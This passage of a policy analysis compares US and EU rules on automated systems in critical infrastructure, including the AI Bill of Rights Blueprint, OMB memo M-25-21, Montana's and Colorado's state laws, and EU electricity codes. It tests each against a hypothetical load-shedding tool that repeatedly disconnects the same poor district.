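The Blueprint suits a power network better than the Act does in one respect, because OSTP wants organizations to assess and redress harm to communities, including neighborhoods, as well as to individuals. Sorelle Friedler, then an OSTP official, said on a panel recorded in Brookings' *Unpacking the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) that looking at a whole community is one way to identify such harms. Hine and Floridi found this explicit focus on equity between communities unique internationally, and contrasted it with the EU's focus on the individual. The load-shedding tool treats everyone on feeder A as a unit,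 so it makes sense to judge it by its effects on neighborhoods.

### Safe and effective systems

Under the first principle, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asks organizations to consult the public early, test the system in realistic conditions, identify risks to people who never use it, and monitor it for as long as it runs. After testing, an organization may decide not to use the system at all.

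Consultation would be the biggest change for a network company, because residents may not know that the tool exists. Before committing to the tool, the company could hold a meeting in each district to show how it ranks the feeders and ask how an hour without power would affect residents. Those on feeder A might mention home medical equipment or electric heating that a survey of willingness to pay had missed. OSTP wants the company to document such concerns and reconsider the system in light of them.

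OSTP sets a useful baseline for testing, the performance of whatever procedure the tool replaces. If dispatchers used to rotate the outages, Feeder A would have been disconnected three or four times in ten shortages, whereas the tool disconnects it all ten times. The tool still performs better by its own formula because its plan has a lower estimated cost. OSTP does not specify how to measure the fairness of an allocation, but it wants reports to include differences in impact between demographic groups, which could reveal the change.

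OSTP also asks for a written justification of each kind of data, with particular care for the quantity a system predicts. The value of lost load deserves the same care, even though the tool takes it as an input instead of predicting it. The company would have to explain why the amount customers would pay to avoid an outage is a good measure of the harm it does them. Unlike the Act's rules on data, the Blueprint covers this number whatever its source.

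Independent evaluation is harder to arrange. OSTP wants researchers, journalists and auditors to have access to the system and samples of its data, within the limits of security and the law. A power company cannot let outsiders into its control software, but it could give them a separate copy of the formula, the three values and the records of past shortages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that such evaluations are pointless until there are standards for auditing AI. That objection has some force for a neural network that forecasts shortages, but little for a formula that any engineer can recalculate.

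### Protection from algorithmic discrimination

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy defines algorithmic discrimination as unjustified different treatment or impacts that disfavor people because of race, sex, age, disability or another characteristic protected by law. The list does not include poverty, so disconnecting the poorest district ten times is not algorithmic discrimination under this definition unless its residents also differ from those of other districts in a protected characteristic.

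OSTP defines equity more broadly, to include people harmed by persistent poverty or inequality. It asks for an equity assessment that covers them at the design stage and wants organizations to reduce disparities that violate equity goals. The company therefore needs to count the hours without power per household both by protected group and by income, because the problem would be visible immediately in the count by income.

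The Blueprint's technical companion describes a widely used health-care algorithm that predicted patients' medical needs from the cost of their past care. Black patients generally had less access to care, so their care had cost less than that of white patients with similar illnesses, and the algorithm underestimated their needs. The value of lost load can have much the same flaw, because surveys of willingness to pay can undervalue outages in poor districts. The researchers who found the bias in the health-care algorithm reduced it by using other measures, such as active chronic conditions. A power company could similarly count the households on each feeder that depend on medical equipment or electric heating.

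OSTP calls an input a proxy if it is highly correlated with a demographic characteristic, and it asks organizations to test for such correlations. Three feeders are too few for a meaningful test, but a real network with several hundred would provide enough data. An organization that finds a proxy should remove it, or at least keep it from having too much weight. If the company removed the value of lost load, the tool would have nothing left to minimize. The company could instead measure the value differently or cap how many times it switches off a feeder.

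OSTP also asks organizations to compare several models, choose the one with the least adverse impact, and document a justification for any remaining disparity. It does not specify what counts as a justification, so a company could write "lowest total cost" and leave the plan unchanged.

Publicity is the main safeguard against this. Whenever possible, the company should publish an algorithmic impact assessment that includes the results of the consultation, the disparity tests and any attempts to reduce the disparities. A short table of outages by district would be enough to show residents that feeder A went off ten times and the other two never did.

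### Data privacy

Under the third principle, organizations should collect only the data they strictly need, ask permission where they can, set dates for deleting data, and tell people on request what they hold. The load-shedding tool raises few privacy problems because it works with the total load on each feeder. The company should check whether anyone has added household data the tool doesn't need. Detailed meter readings can reveal when people are at home, and OSTP treats behavioral data and data about the home environment as sensitive.

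Consent does not work for measurements of a shared feeder, because one household cannot withdraw its consumption from the total. The Blueprint accepts other safeguards where consent is not possible. The obvious one here is to add up the household readings before they reach the tool.

A list of homes with medical equipment is different, because it contains health data about identifiable people. OSTP would expect consent and an ethical review before the company used such data in decisions that might limit access to a service. A voluntary register would fit these expectations. OSTP also wants people to be able to refuse without adverse effects, as far as the use allows. The company cannot fully meet that aim, because it cannot protect people on ventilators if it does not know where they are.

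Article 4a of the Act does not cover such a register, but the Blueprint would not stop the company from keeping one for as long as it has a documented need.

Privacy could also conflict with the tests for discrimination, which need demographic information. OSTP recommends storing that information separately from the data the tool uses, and using only a sample where one is enough.

### Notice and explanation

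The Blueprint calls for a public, plain-language description of the whole system, including people's role in it. The description should name the organizations that designed each component and the one that uses the system. The power company could do this on a single web page stating who supplies the forecast, who set the three values and how the tool ranks the feeders. The company should update the page if the tool starts deciding how much load to cut or opening the switches itself.

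The explanation principle is harder to apply because OSTP promises explanations to "you", the person affected. A resident who asks why the power went off can learn that their feeder had the lowest estimated outage cost. That answer is correct, but it is the same for thousands of neighbors and contains nothing about the resident. A rejected borrower may find an error in a credit file and ask the lender to correct it, but a resident of a disconnected district usually has no personal record to correct.

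The best reading is that the district receives the explanation. OSTP defines an explanation broadly, as any mechanism that gives its recipients the understanding they need for a stated purpose. For a district that wants to contest its treatment, the company could publish the three values, the number of outages on each feeder, and the change that would have altered the result. Residents on feeder A would then see how far their value would have to rise before the tool disconnected a different feeder, and they could use this to challenge the survey behind the values.

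When the consequences are serious, OSTP wants organizations to use "only fully transparent models". Hine and Floridi object that "fully transparent" is unclear, that many machine-learning systems are inherently inscrutable, and that the demand could rule out beneficial uses. The load-shedding formula would satisfy any version of the requirement, but a neural network that forecasts shortages would fail a strict one. The company could reasonably apply the requirement to the rule that selects a district, which is what residents are most likely to contest, and publish a record of the forecast's errors. This would be a compromise, because OSTP wants people to be able to explain the system's full behavior in advance.

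### Human alternatives and fallback

The last principle includes a right to opt out of an automated system "where appropriate". A single household on a shared grid cannot physically opt out, because one switch disconnects everyone on the feeder. A whole district could opt out only by passing its outages to another. OSTP ties appropriateness to reasonable expectations, and few people would expect a private alternative to the local network. The company can still offer protection from the worst effects of an outage, such as a battery for a home ventilator. If the consultation showed that residents rejected the tool, the company could go back to a rotation set by dispatchers.

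Under this principle, people should also have access to someone who can quickly consider and remedy a problem. In time-critical systems, OSTP wants this review to be available immediately or, where possible, before the harm occurs. One of its examples is a building manager who can open a door if the automated card reader fails. If the load-shedding tool opens switches within seconds, nobody can hear an appeal first, so the review has to take place before the shortage. Dispatchers could examine the order of disconnection before the winter and again after every outage. After feeder A's third outage, a reviewer could move it to the end of the order.

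The Blueprint says a successful appeal should reverse the earlier consequences and keep the error from recurring. Although the company cannot give back an hour of lost electricity, it can prevent another mistaken disconnection.

A stricter rule applies in "sensitive domains" such as health, employment and criminal justice, where automated systems should not intervene directly in high-risk situations without human consideration. OSTP does not name electricity as one of these domains, although its list is not exhaustive. Extending the rule to automatic load shedding would be unwise, because waiting for a person's approval could let the whole network collapse.

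Review also achieves little if the reviewer is afraid to act. At the Brookings panel, Jerome Greco of the Legal Aid Society, which defends people in criminal cases, doubted that having a human in the loop helps much. He observed that judges who follow a system's advice are safe even if the result is terrible, but take the blame if they override it and turn out to be wrong. The companion describes a similar case in a hospital, where software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's. Even after the patient found the cause, the doctors were afraid to override the system, and she went without pain relief.

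Dispatchers could face the same pressure. The company should tell them in writing that it will not punish reasonable overrides, and it should track how often they make them. If dispatchers never change a selection all winter, the company should find out why.

### The Blueprint and the Act side by side

The table applies if the tool is a high-risk infrastructure system under the Act. The last column describes only European enforcement because no authority enforces the Blueprint's principles.

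| Principle | Scope | Who is protected | Enforcement in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | **Blueprint:** any automated system with a meaningful effect. **Act:** high-risk AI systems (Articles 9 and 15) | **Blueprint:** individuals and communities, including people who never use the system. **Act:** people whose health, safety or fundamental rights are at risk | National authorities can order changes and impose fines |
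| Protection from algorithmic discrimination | **Blueprint:** the whole system, including its objective function. **Act:** data (Article 10) and risks to fundamental rights (Article 9) | **Blueprint:** legally protected groups and, through equity assessments, people in persistent poverty. **Act:** people protected by EU law on discrimination and fundamental rights | The same authorities; equality bodies can obtain documents |
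| Data privacy | **Blueprint:** personal data in any covered system. **Act:** mainly sensitive data used to correct bias (Article 4a), while the General Data Protection Regulation covers personal data in general | **Blueprint:** people whose data the system uses, and communities under surveillance. **Act:** people whose sensitive data an organization processes | Data protection authorities |
| Notice and explanation | **Blueprint:** a public description and an explanation of outcomes. **Act:** notice of use (Article 26(11)), but no individual right to an explanation for infrastructure | **Blueprint:** anyone affected. **Act:** people whom the decisions concern, which may not include everyone on a feeder | National authorities, for the notice |
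| Human alternatives and fallback | **Blueprint:** opting out where appropriate, appeal and fallback. **Act:** the operator's ability to override and stop the system (Article 14) | **Blueprint:** affected people, who can ask for a review themselves. **Act:** people at risk, who depend on the operator's staff to intervene | National authorities |

The two documents differ most for the simplest tool. All five of the Blueprint's principles apply to the version that sorts three numbers, but none of the Act's duties in the table do. For the version that opens the switches, a European company must keep files that an authority can inspect, or risk a fine. An American company's assessment is voluntary, so the company could abandon it if the results were unfavorable.

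A European operator could also use the Blueprint's consultation and impact assessment to fill a gap in the Act, which does not require a fundamental rights assessment for infrastructure. Nothing in the Act prevents a company from doing so.

### Complaints about vagueness

Much of the early criticism was that the Blueprint was too vague. Hendrix asked Venkatasubramanian about a headline in which the technology site Protocol complained that the document lacked specific recommendations for AI rules. Earlier in the interview, Venkatasubramanian had said that it runs to 73 pages because OSTP tried to explain how to achieve each protection. He added that the office had tried out ideas with federal agencies while drafting it.

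For infrastructure, the critics are partly right. The companion specifies what an impact assessment should contain, in enough detail for a company to write one. But it gives no threshold for an acceptable disparity, and because "meaningfully" is imprecise, a utility must decide for itself whether many of its tools are covered.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also complained that the drafting process was not open enough, since OSTP's only formal request for information concerned biometrics. Venkatasubramanian pointed to the office's wider public consultation. None of the consultation's six panels focused on power or water, although one on consumer rights covered smart city products. This may help explain why the companion has so little about networks.

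In January 2023, Frank Lucas and James Comer, two Republican committee chairs in the House, wrote that the Blueprint conflicted with the AI Risk Management Framework on matters as basic as the definition of AI (MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Seek Answers on OSTP’s AI Bill of Rights*). The framework is voluntary guidance that Congress had ordered from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Arati Prabhakar, who directed OSTP, replied that the documents "are not contradictory", because the Blueprint does not define AI and covers the broader group of automated systems (FedScoop's *White House science adviser defends ‘conflicting’ AI frameworks released by Biden admin*). She is correct that the Blueprint does not define AI, but a company that uses both documents still has to check two different scopes.

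### Complaints about force and exemptions

Common Dreams' *AI Bill of Rights* (2022) reports that Khari Johnson of Wired called the Blueprint "toothless against Big Tech". Hine and Floridi expected the private sector to largely ignore it unless Congress or the states passed laws. Brookings' *Opportunities and blind spots in the White House’s Blueprint* adds that companies often profit from AI's opacity, so self-regulation is an unreliable protection.

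The Blueprint's defenders did not dispute that it is not binding. Venkatasubramanian said that OSTP cannot make laws or regulations, and that the document was meant as a start for state legislatures, agencies and advocates to build on. In Lawfare, Engler argued that criticizing the Blueprint as toothless misses the point because federal agencies would do the real enforcement. But he told Hendrix that calling a non-binding document a bill of rights was probably a communications error.

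Engler's argument is weaker for infrastructure than for hiring or credit. The agency projects he lists cover areas such as commercial surveillance, health care and property valuation, but not power, water or traffic. He also reports that when the White House budget office asked agencies in December 2020 to describe their authority over AI, the Department of Transportation did not respond and the Department of Energy answered that it had no information. The two departments closest to grids and roads had therefore given little sign that they would turn the principles into rules.

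The sharpest criticism concerned law enforcement and national security. OSTP states in an opening disclaimer that the principles do not limit any lawful activity of a government agency, including policing and intelligence work. Harlan Yu, director of the civil rights group Upturn, told the Brookings panel that he was "extremely troubled" by this disclaimer, although he recognized that it was politically necessary. Greco called the exemption the most disappointing part of the Blueprint, and the ACLU wanted no loopholes or carve-outs. Some critics quoted by Gizmodo feared that the Blueprint could make harmful uses of AI seem normal.

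The replies on this point had little substance. Friedler, who sat on the same panel, did not directly address the exemption. Venkatasubramanian acknowledged to Hendrix that there was "very little governance" of investigative technology and called the use of AI in law enforcement "still work in progress".

The disclaimer also matters for infrastructure because its wording covers more than the police. A city-owned utility or traffic department is arguably a government agency, so it could cite the disclaimer to set aside any of the five principles. Traffic cameras that also read license plates for the police raise a further problem, because OSTP accepts that notice may not be appropriate in law enforcement. A city that adopts the Blueprint for its own networks should state in writing that it will not rely on the disclaimer and specify which police uses of the data it exempts.

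## US rules on AI in infrastructure since the Blueprint was withdrawn

The Blueprint was meant as a starting point for agencies and legislatures, and the federal government applied parts of it to its own use of AI. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to set minimum practices for federal agencies. The order drew several of these from the Blueprint, including public consultation, notice, checks for algorithmic discrimination and human review of harmful decisions.

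OMB carried this out in March 2024 with memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The memo set minimum practices for AI that affects people's safety or rights, and listed uses that agencies had to presume did so. The uses presumed to affect safety included electrical grids, dams, water systems and traffic control.

### Withdrawal without repeal

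President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and the Blueprint disappeared from the White House website when the administration changed. Only the revocation had a legal effect, because the Blueprint had never been binding. The National Archives still hosts the Blueprint on its copy of the Biden White House site.

M-24-10 remained in force for about ten weeks after the order was revoked. Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed on 23 January, made American dominance in AI the government's aim. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memo from OMB director Russell Vought usually called M-25-21, replaced M-24-10 on 3 April. OMB still had to issue guidance because Congress had required it in a 2020 law. The new memo links to the archived Biden site for a circular on information security that agencies must still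 follow, so a document's presence on that site does not mean it has lapsed.

M-25-21 appears to still be in force. OMB's list of memoranda, which runs to 24 June 2026, shows no replacement. A later memo, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), covers the purchase of language models and has little relevance to software that schedules a grid.

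### What M-25-21 treats as high-impact

The memo replaces the two earlier groups with one, "high-impact AI". An AI use is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the interests the memo lists, including human health and safety, critical infrastructure, civil rights, and access to critical government resources or services.

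If a federal agency ran the three feeders, OMB memo M-25-21 would not cover the version of the load-shedding tool that sorts three hand-set numbers, because the memo excludes systems whose behavior people define entirely through rules. Adding a trained forecast of shortages would bring the tool under the memo. OMB adds that having few parameters or little training data does not make a system too simple to count as AI, so the long European argument over logistic regression hardly arises under the memo. M-25-21 excludes a hand-written pump scheduler more clearly than the EU Act does.

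The list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes traffic control systems and the safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, but it no longer mentions grids, dams or water systems individually. These are still critical infrastructure in any ordinary sense, but an agency now has to decide for itself which of their functions are safety-critical. An agency can also rebut the presumption if an official explains in writing to its chief AI officer why a use does not meet the definition of high-impact.

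The version of the tool that opens the switches would be presumed high-impact. The version that only selects a feeder is harder to classify. If the selection is not a safety-critical function, no presumption applies, but the general definition might still cover it because losing power significantly affects access to a service. That depends on whether electricity from a federal agency counts as a "critical government resource or service", which OMB does not explain. By contrast, under the European Commission's draft test for infrastructure, only physical harm counts.

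Human approval does not take a tool out of the high-impact class. But an agency can argue that a tool's output is not a "principal basis" for the decision, for example because dispatchers weigh the forecast against several other sources. This is the easiest way to keep a forecasting tool out of the memo's high-impact class, and outsiders will find the claim hard to check.

### The minimum practices

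The table applies the practices to the load-shedding tool. The last column gives the number of high-impact uses, out of 445 across the government, for which agencies reported the practice as established. These counts come from AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register built from OMB's data file.

| Practice | For the load-shedding tool | Reported as established |
|---|---|---|
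| Testing before deployment | Try the tool on past shortages and plan for the risks found | 45 |
| Impact assessment | Compare the tool with the procedure it replaces, and record its data, costs and effects on civil rights | 37 |
| Independent review, as part of the assessment | Have someone in the agency who did not develop the tool look for gaps | 37 |
| Monitoring | Check for declining performance and possible breaches of civil rights or privacy law | 40 |
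| Operator training | Train dispatchers on this particular tool | 45 |
| Human oversight and a fail-safe | Keep a fallback disconnection plan | 37 |
| Review and appeal | Let affected people ask for a timely human review, "when appropriate" | 16 |
| Public feedback | Give residents a way to comment, "where appropriate" | 47 |

OMB accepts that some safety mechanisms, which would include automatic load shedding, have to act before a person could approve them.

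These rules go further than the EU Act in requiring a federal grid operator to write an impact assessment that covers civil rights. The Act exempts infrastructure from its equivalent assessment. Comparing the tool with the procedure it replaces could also reveal the ten disconnections of feeder A, but only if the agency chooses to count outages by district.

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* emphasizes how much of the Biden-era process survived, including testing, impact assessments, monitoring and human intervention. There is less continuity on fairness and transparency. M-24-10 required agencies to assess effects on equity and to notify people harmed by certain decisions. M-25-21 refers instead to *unlawful* discrimination, which does not cover poverty as such, and none of its minimum practices requires agencies to notify people or explain decisions.

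Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document these practices, and must safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply. A small, temporary pilot is exempt if the chief AI officer certifies it. People should be able to opt out of the pilot "when possible", but opting out is not possible on a shared feeder. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice that would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must report a waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and renew it every year. A grid operator could plausibly claim an unacceptable impediment whenever a practice slowed down its control room.

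Memo M-25-21 creates no rights for the public, so a resident who lost power ten times could read a published waiver but could not sue under the memo to overturn it.

### Which operators are bound

M-25-21 binds executive departments, military departments, government corporations and independent regulatory agencies. It therefore covers the Bonneville Power Administration, one of four power marketing administrations in the Department of Energy. Bonneville's *Strategic Plan Companion* says it supplies about a third of the electricity used in the Pacific Northwest and owns the vast majority of the region's high-voltage transmission. M-25-21 also covers the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government corporation, and the federal agencies that run dams.

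Memo M-25-21 does not apply to investor-owned power companies, city waterworks or state traffic departments. It also excludes the governments of the District of Columbia and the territories, and federally owned facilities that contractors run. An energy regulator must follow the memo when it uses AI in its own work, but the memo does not govern the rules the regulator writes for utilities. Much of the country's critical infrastructure is privately owned, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

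This leaves out most of the decisions that matter in the load-shedding example. A transmission operator such as Bonneville may determine that a region has to reduce its demand, but the local utility usually chooses which feeders to cut off. Federal rules on AI can therefore apply to the forecast of a shortage without applying to the choice of which districts lose power.

### What the inventories disclose

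Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires them to include uses that are planned, being piloted, in operation or retired, as well as AI embedded in other systems. The inclusion of embedded AI is important for a utility because its forecasting model may be one module in a larger control system.

The 2025 inventories list 3,611 uses of AI. The Department of Energy reported 340, of which 29 are high-impact. Veterans Affairs, Justice and Homeland Security together account for 384 of the 445 high-impact uses, so the designation applies mostly to benefits, health care and policing. Agencies placed 131 uses under energy and environment and 79 under transportation, but these categories do not separate software that runs a network from software used to study one.

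One entry, the Department of Energy's AI-powered workflow for emergency operations, comes fairly close to network operations. FedScoop reports that the department gave no information about how it manages the risks. Dia Adams, board chair of the think tank The AI Table, told FedScoop that such tools need audit trails and stress tests under rare conditions. The stress tests would be especially valuable for load shedding.

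TVA reports that it has identified no high-impact uses, which it describes as uses that "directly affect individual rights or public safety". OMB's definition is broader because it also includes significant effects on critical infrastructure and doesn't require effects to be direct. TVA may well be right that it has no high-impact uses, but its description doesn't show that it applied OMB's full definition.

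For each practice in the table, agencies left the answer blank for about 71% of high-impact uses. Agencies had to publish their inventories by 28 January 2026, more than two months before the compliance deadline, and FedScoop found that some changed their disclosures when that deadline came, so the blanks don't prove neglect. But an outsider cannot tell from the inventory whether most high-impact tools have been tested. Agencies also decided that 110 uses presumed to be high-impact were not, so rebutting the presumption is fairly common.

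The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) gives offices a checklist for identifying high-impact AI and provides for reviews of technology purchases and an annual survey, but otherwise relies on self-reporting. So an engineer who thinks of a dispatch model as ordinary optimization may never report it. The plan does not discuss Bonneville or any other power marketing administration. Some federal dams will also be missing from the inventories because the Army Corps of Engineers runs them, and its parent, the Defense Department, is exempt from listing its individual uses of AI, although it must still apply the minimum practices.

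### Montana's risk policy for critical facilities

Private and municipal utilities have to look to state law. The clearest example of a state AI statute that deals with infrastructure is Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), which requires a risk management policy when a "critical artificial intelligence system" controls a critical infrastructure facility in whole or in part. The duty falls on the deployer, which can be any individual, company or other organization, so it covers private utilities and probably municipal ones.

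The list of facilities in Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) includes power lines, substations, electrical control centers, water treatment plants, pump stations and dams, but not road traffic control. A signal controller trained by reinforcement learning therefore carries no duty under this section, although it is high-risk in the EU if a critical entity runs it.

Montana's law defines only systems based on machine learning as AI, so it does not cover the hand-written pump scheduler. It also expressly excludes spreadsheets. The law exempts narrow procedural tasks, preparatory tasks and improvements to completed human work, much as Article 6(3) of the EU Act does, but it does not require anyone to document or register the exemption.

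If the load-shedding company operated in Montana and its tool used a trained forecast, the main uncertainty would be whether selecting a feeder is a "consequential decision". To count as critical, a system must make such a decision or be a substantial factor in one. The legislature did not define "consequential decision", which in other state AI laws usually refers to decisions about an individual's job, loan or housing. With that meaning, the Montana provision would cover almost no infrastructure software, so a court would probably read the term more broadly.

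The duty is light. The company writes the policy after it deploys the system, and the act sets no deadline. The policy must be reasonable and take account of a recognized framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or "ISO/IEC 4200", presumably a misprint for the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001. The company does not have to publish the policy or file it with anyone, and the act contains no penalty. "A plan prepared under federal requirements" also counts as compliance, and the act does not expressly require that plan to discuss AI. Nothing requires the company to consider how outages are distributed.

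The original bill was stricter. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that it would have required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. The legislature removed this requirement. It was arguably the most useful part of the bill for a control room, because a written risk policy does not help a dispatcher whose software is opening the wrong switches.

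The rest of the act limits state and local government. Restrictions on the use of computing that infringe property or free-expression rights must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The act names the risk policy for infrastructure as one such interest. A Montana city that capped repeated disconnections chosen by an algorithm might have to defend its rule under this test. It could avoid much of the problem by capping all repeated disconnections, however the utility chooses them.

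An Ohio House committee has reported out a similar bill, the *Ohio Right to Compute Act*. New York's utility regulator has instead ordered utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses, according to Utility Dive. This may be more useful to residents than Montana's law, because someone outside the utility will at least know that a tool exists.

### Colorado's law and the individual consumer

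Colorado passed the best-known state AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The replacement applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It covers automated tools that materially influence "consequential decisions" about consumers. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* lists the areas covered: education, employment, residential real estate, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. The legislature dropped the original law's duty of care and its requirement for impact assessments.

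Utilities are not on the list. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) explains that covered tools must also process personal data. The load-shedding tool uses only totals for each feeder, so the law is very unlikely to apply to it.

A city-owned utility is a slightly harder case, because its electricity might count as an essential government service. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the category as including "eligibility and renewal determinations". That wording fits software that decides who receives help with a bill much better than software that switches off a feeder. Colorado's law could still cover any utility's office software, such as a tool that screens job applicants. California's privacy regulations are narrower still, because they leave out government services and apply only where technology substantially replaces human decision-making.

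### Federal pressure on state laws

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws without passing a comparable law of its own. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considers onerous. Under the order, states with such laws could also lose some federal broadband money.

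An executive order cannot override a state statute by itself, so a utility in Montana still has to write its policy. The order does add uncertainty, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* observes of Colorado. Montana's act seems unlikely to draw a lawsuit because it mostly restrains regulators. A state that required fairness tests for infrastructure algorithms would run a greater risk. States have continued to legislate. *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws* gives examples, including an Ohio ban on using AI to imitate a person's voice to sell a product. Like that ban, the typical example has nothing to do with infrastructure networks.

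In legislative recommendations published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI and to rely instead on existing agencies with expertise in their sectors. This is a reasonable approach to power grids, where a general AI regulator would know little about frequency control. However, it works only if the sector regulators address AI, and in 2020 the Department of Energy had no information to give when OMB asked what authority the department had over it.

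### Guidance that operators can adopt

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is the most widely used voluntary guidance. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. For the load-shedding tool, mapping would include identifying who lives on each feeder, and measuring could include counting their outages. The framework does not define an acceptable result for either. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, but did not propose abandoning it. In April 2026, NIST published a concept note for a version specific to critical infrastructure. Montana's law gives the general framework a small legal role by requiring utilities there to consider it or an equivalent.

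The Department of Homeland Security published a framework for AI in critical infrastructure in November 2024. It divides responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, public bodies and civil society. It encourages operators to monitor how their AI performs and to be open with the public about using it. The framework has always been voluntary, so a utility can still follow it regardless of the current administration's view.

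In December 2025, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies in several countries published the most specific advice on control rooms. It covers AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies recommend human oversight and fail-safes, and advise that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in these systems. A conventional solver with a trained forecast raises different problems, but the advice on returning safely to manual control applies equally well, and following it would restore what Montana's legislature took out.

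Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) is written for electric utilities and grid operators, and the American Public Power Association includes the laboratory's Cognito tool among its resources for community-owned utilities. The workbook takes a utility through five steps, starting with identifying where AI could fix a gap in its operations. It then sorts possible uses by how serious their consequences are and whether the technology is ready. The utility selects the use that best fits its own "risk tolerance". That standard is awkward for load shedding, because the people on feeder A carry most of the risk but have no say in how much to tolerate.

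## Sector rules for electricity, water and road traffic

Electricity, water and traffic laws cover many of the interruptions that matter to residents, whether or not the operator's software counts as AI. How well these laws protect people depends on the rules for cutting them off or making them wait, whom the operator must tell, and who investigates failures. In the EU, a company also has to know where a sector's own law applies instead of the AI Act.

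### Where the Act gives way

The Act's duties apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, the Act's list of EU product laws, such as lifts. Section B covers road and farm vehicles, aircraft, trains and ship equipment. Under Article 2(2), only the rule for classifying AI systems as high-risk and a few other provisions apply to these products. The European Commission must take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for cars or aircraft, but a carmaker does not have to follow the Act's high-risk chapter directly.

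The European Union moved machinery from Section A to Section B in the 2026 amendment because applying two laws to the same machine might lead to overlaps. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. The Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. This duty is stricter than the one for aviation because the machinery rules must *reflect* the Act's requirements.

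The Commission has to carry over the technical requirements and the articles on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports, all of which concern the manufacturer. The list leaves out Article 26, which contains most of the deployer's duties. A powered sluice gate with a built-in AI safety function is probably machinery, so the waterworks that runs it may have no duty under the Act to assign trained staff to oversee it. The waterworks would still have that duty if the gate's AI also counted as a safety component of the water supply under Annex III.

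To reduce duplication, the amendment also lets the Commission limit the matching duties in the Act where a law in Section A already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

Annex I of the EU AI Act does not list the laws on electricity supply, water supply or traffic management, so a network operator with a high-risk tool must meet all the Act's duties as well as those of its sector. Article 9(10) lets the operator combine the Act's risk management with procedures that other EU laws require, which reduces paperwork but does not remove any duties.

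At a road junction, the full Act covers the signal controller, while vehicle law covers cars' automatic brakes. ERTICO, a European partnership for intelligent transport, gives 2 August 2028 as the date when high-risk obligations take effect for vehicle safety components. However, these obligations reach cars only indirectly, through whatever vehicle rules the Commission adopts.

### Who may lose power under EU law

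*Regulation (EU) 2019/943* (2019) contains the best-known fairness rules in electricity law. Article 12 requires operators to decide which power plants run (dispatch) in a transparent and non-discriminatory way. Under Article 13, an operator that changes the schedule to relieve an overloaded line (redispatch) must use objective criteria, report to the regulator and usually pay for the change.

These rules protect companies that sell electricity and customers who are paid to reduce their use. In the first worked example, a line limit of 70 MW forced 10 MW of production to move from the cheaper power plant to the more expensive one. If the grid operator orders this change outside the market, the owner of the cheaper plant is generally entitled to compensation. The same regulation provides no compensation to a household on feeder A that loses power for an hour. Article 12 would prohibit a dispatch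 program from favoring the operator's own plants, but probably not from always disconnecting the same district.

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017), a network code on emergencies and restoration, sets rules for disconnecting customers. Each transmission operator, the company that runs a high-voltage grid, must design a system defense plan. In continental Europe, where the normal frequency is 50 hertz, automatic devices start to disconnect customers at 49 hertz and disconnect more as the frequency falls. Operators can also disconnect customers manually. The transmission operator decides how much load to disconnect, and the local distribution company disconnects it, as in the load-shedding example.

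The code specifies precisely how much load to cut and how fast, but gives few criteria for choosing which customers to disconnect. One criterion for the automatic scheme is that companies should avoid disconnecting small power plants along with the customers. Two general principles support opposite conclusions about feeder A. A resident could cite the requirement that operators and regulators apply the code without discrimination, while the company could cite the requirement that they seek high overall efficiency at the lowest total cost.

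A defense plan must take account of "high priority significant grid users". According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Network code on electricity emergency and restoration*, the plan must include the terms for disconnecting and reconnecting them. Significant grid users are mainly power plants and large sites connected directly to the transmission grid, so a household with a ventilator does not qualify, and even a hospital often depends on national rules for its protection.

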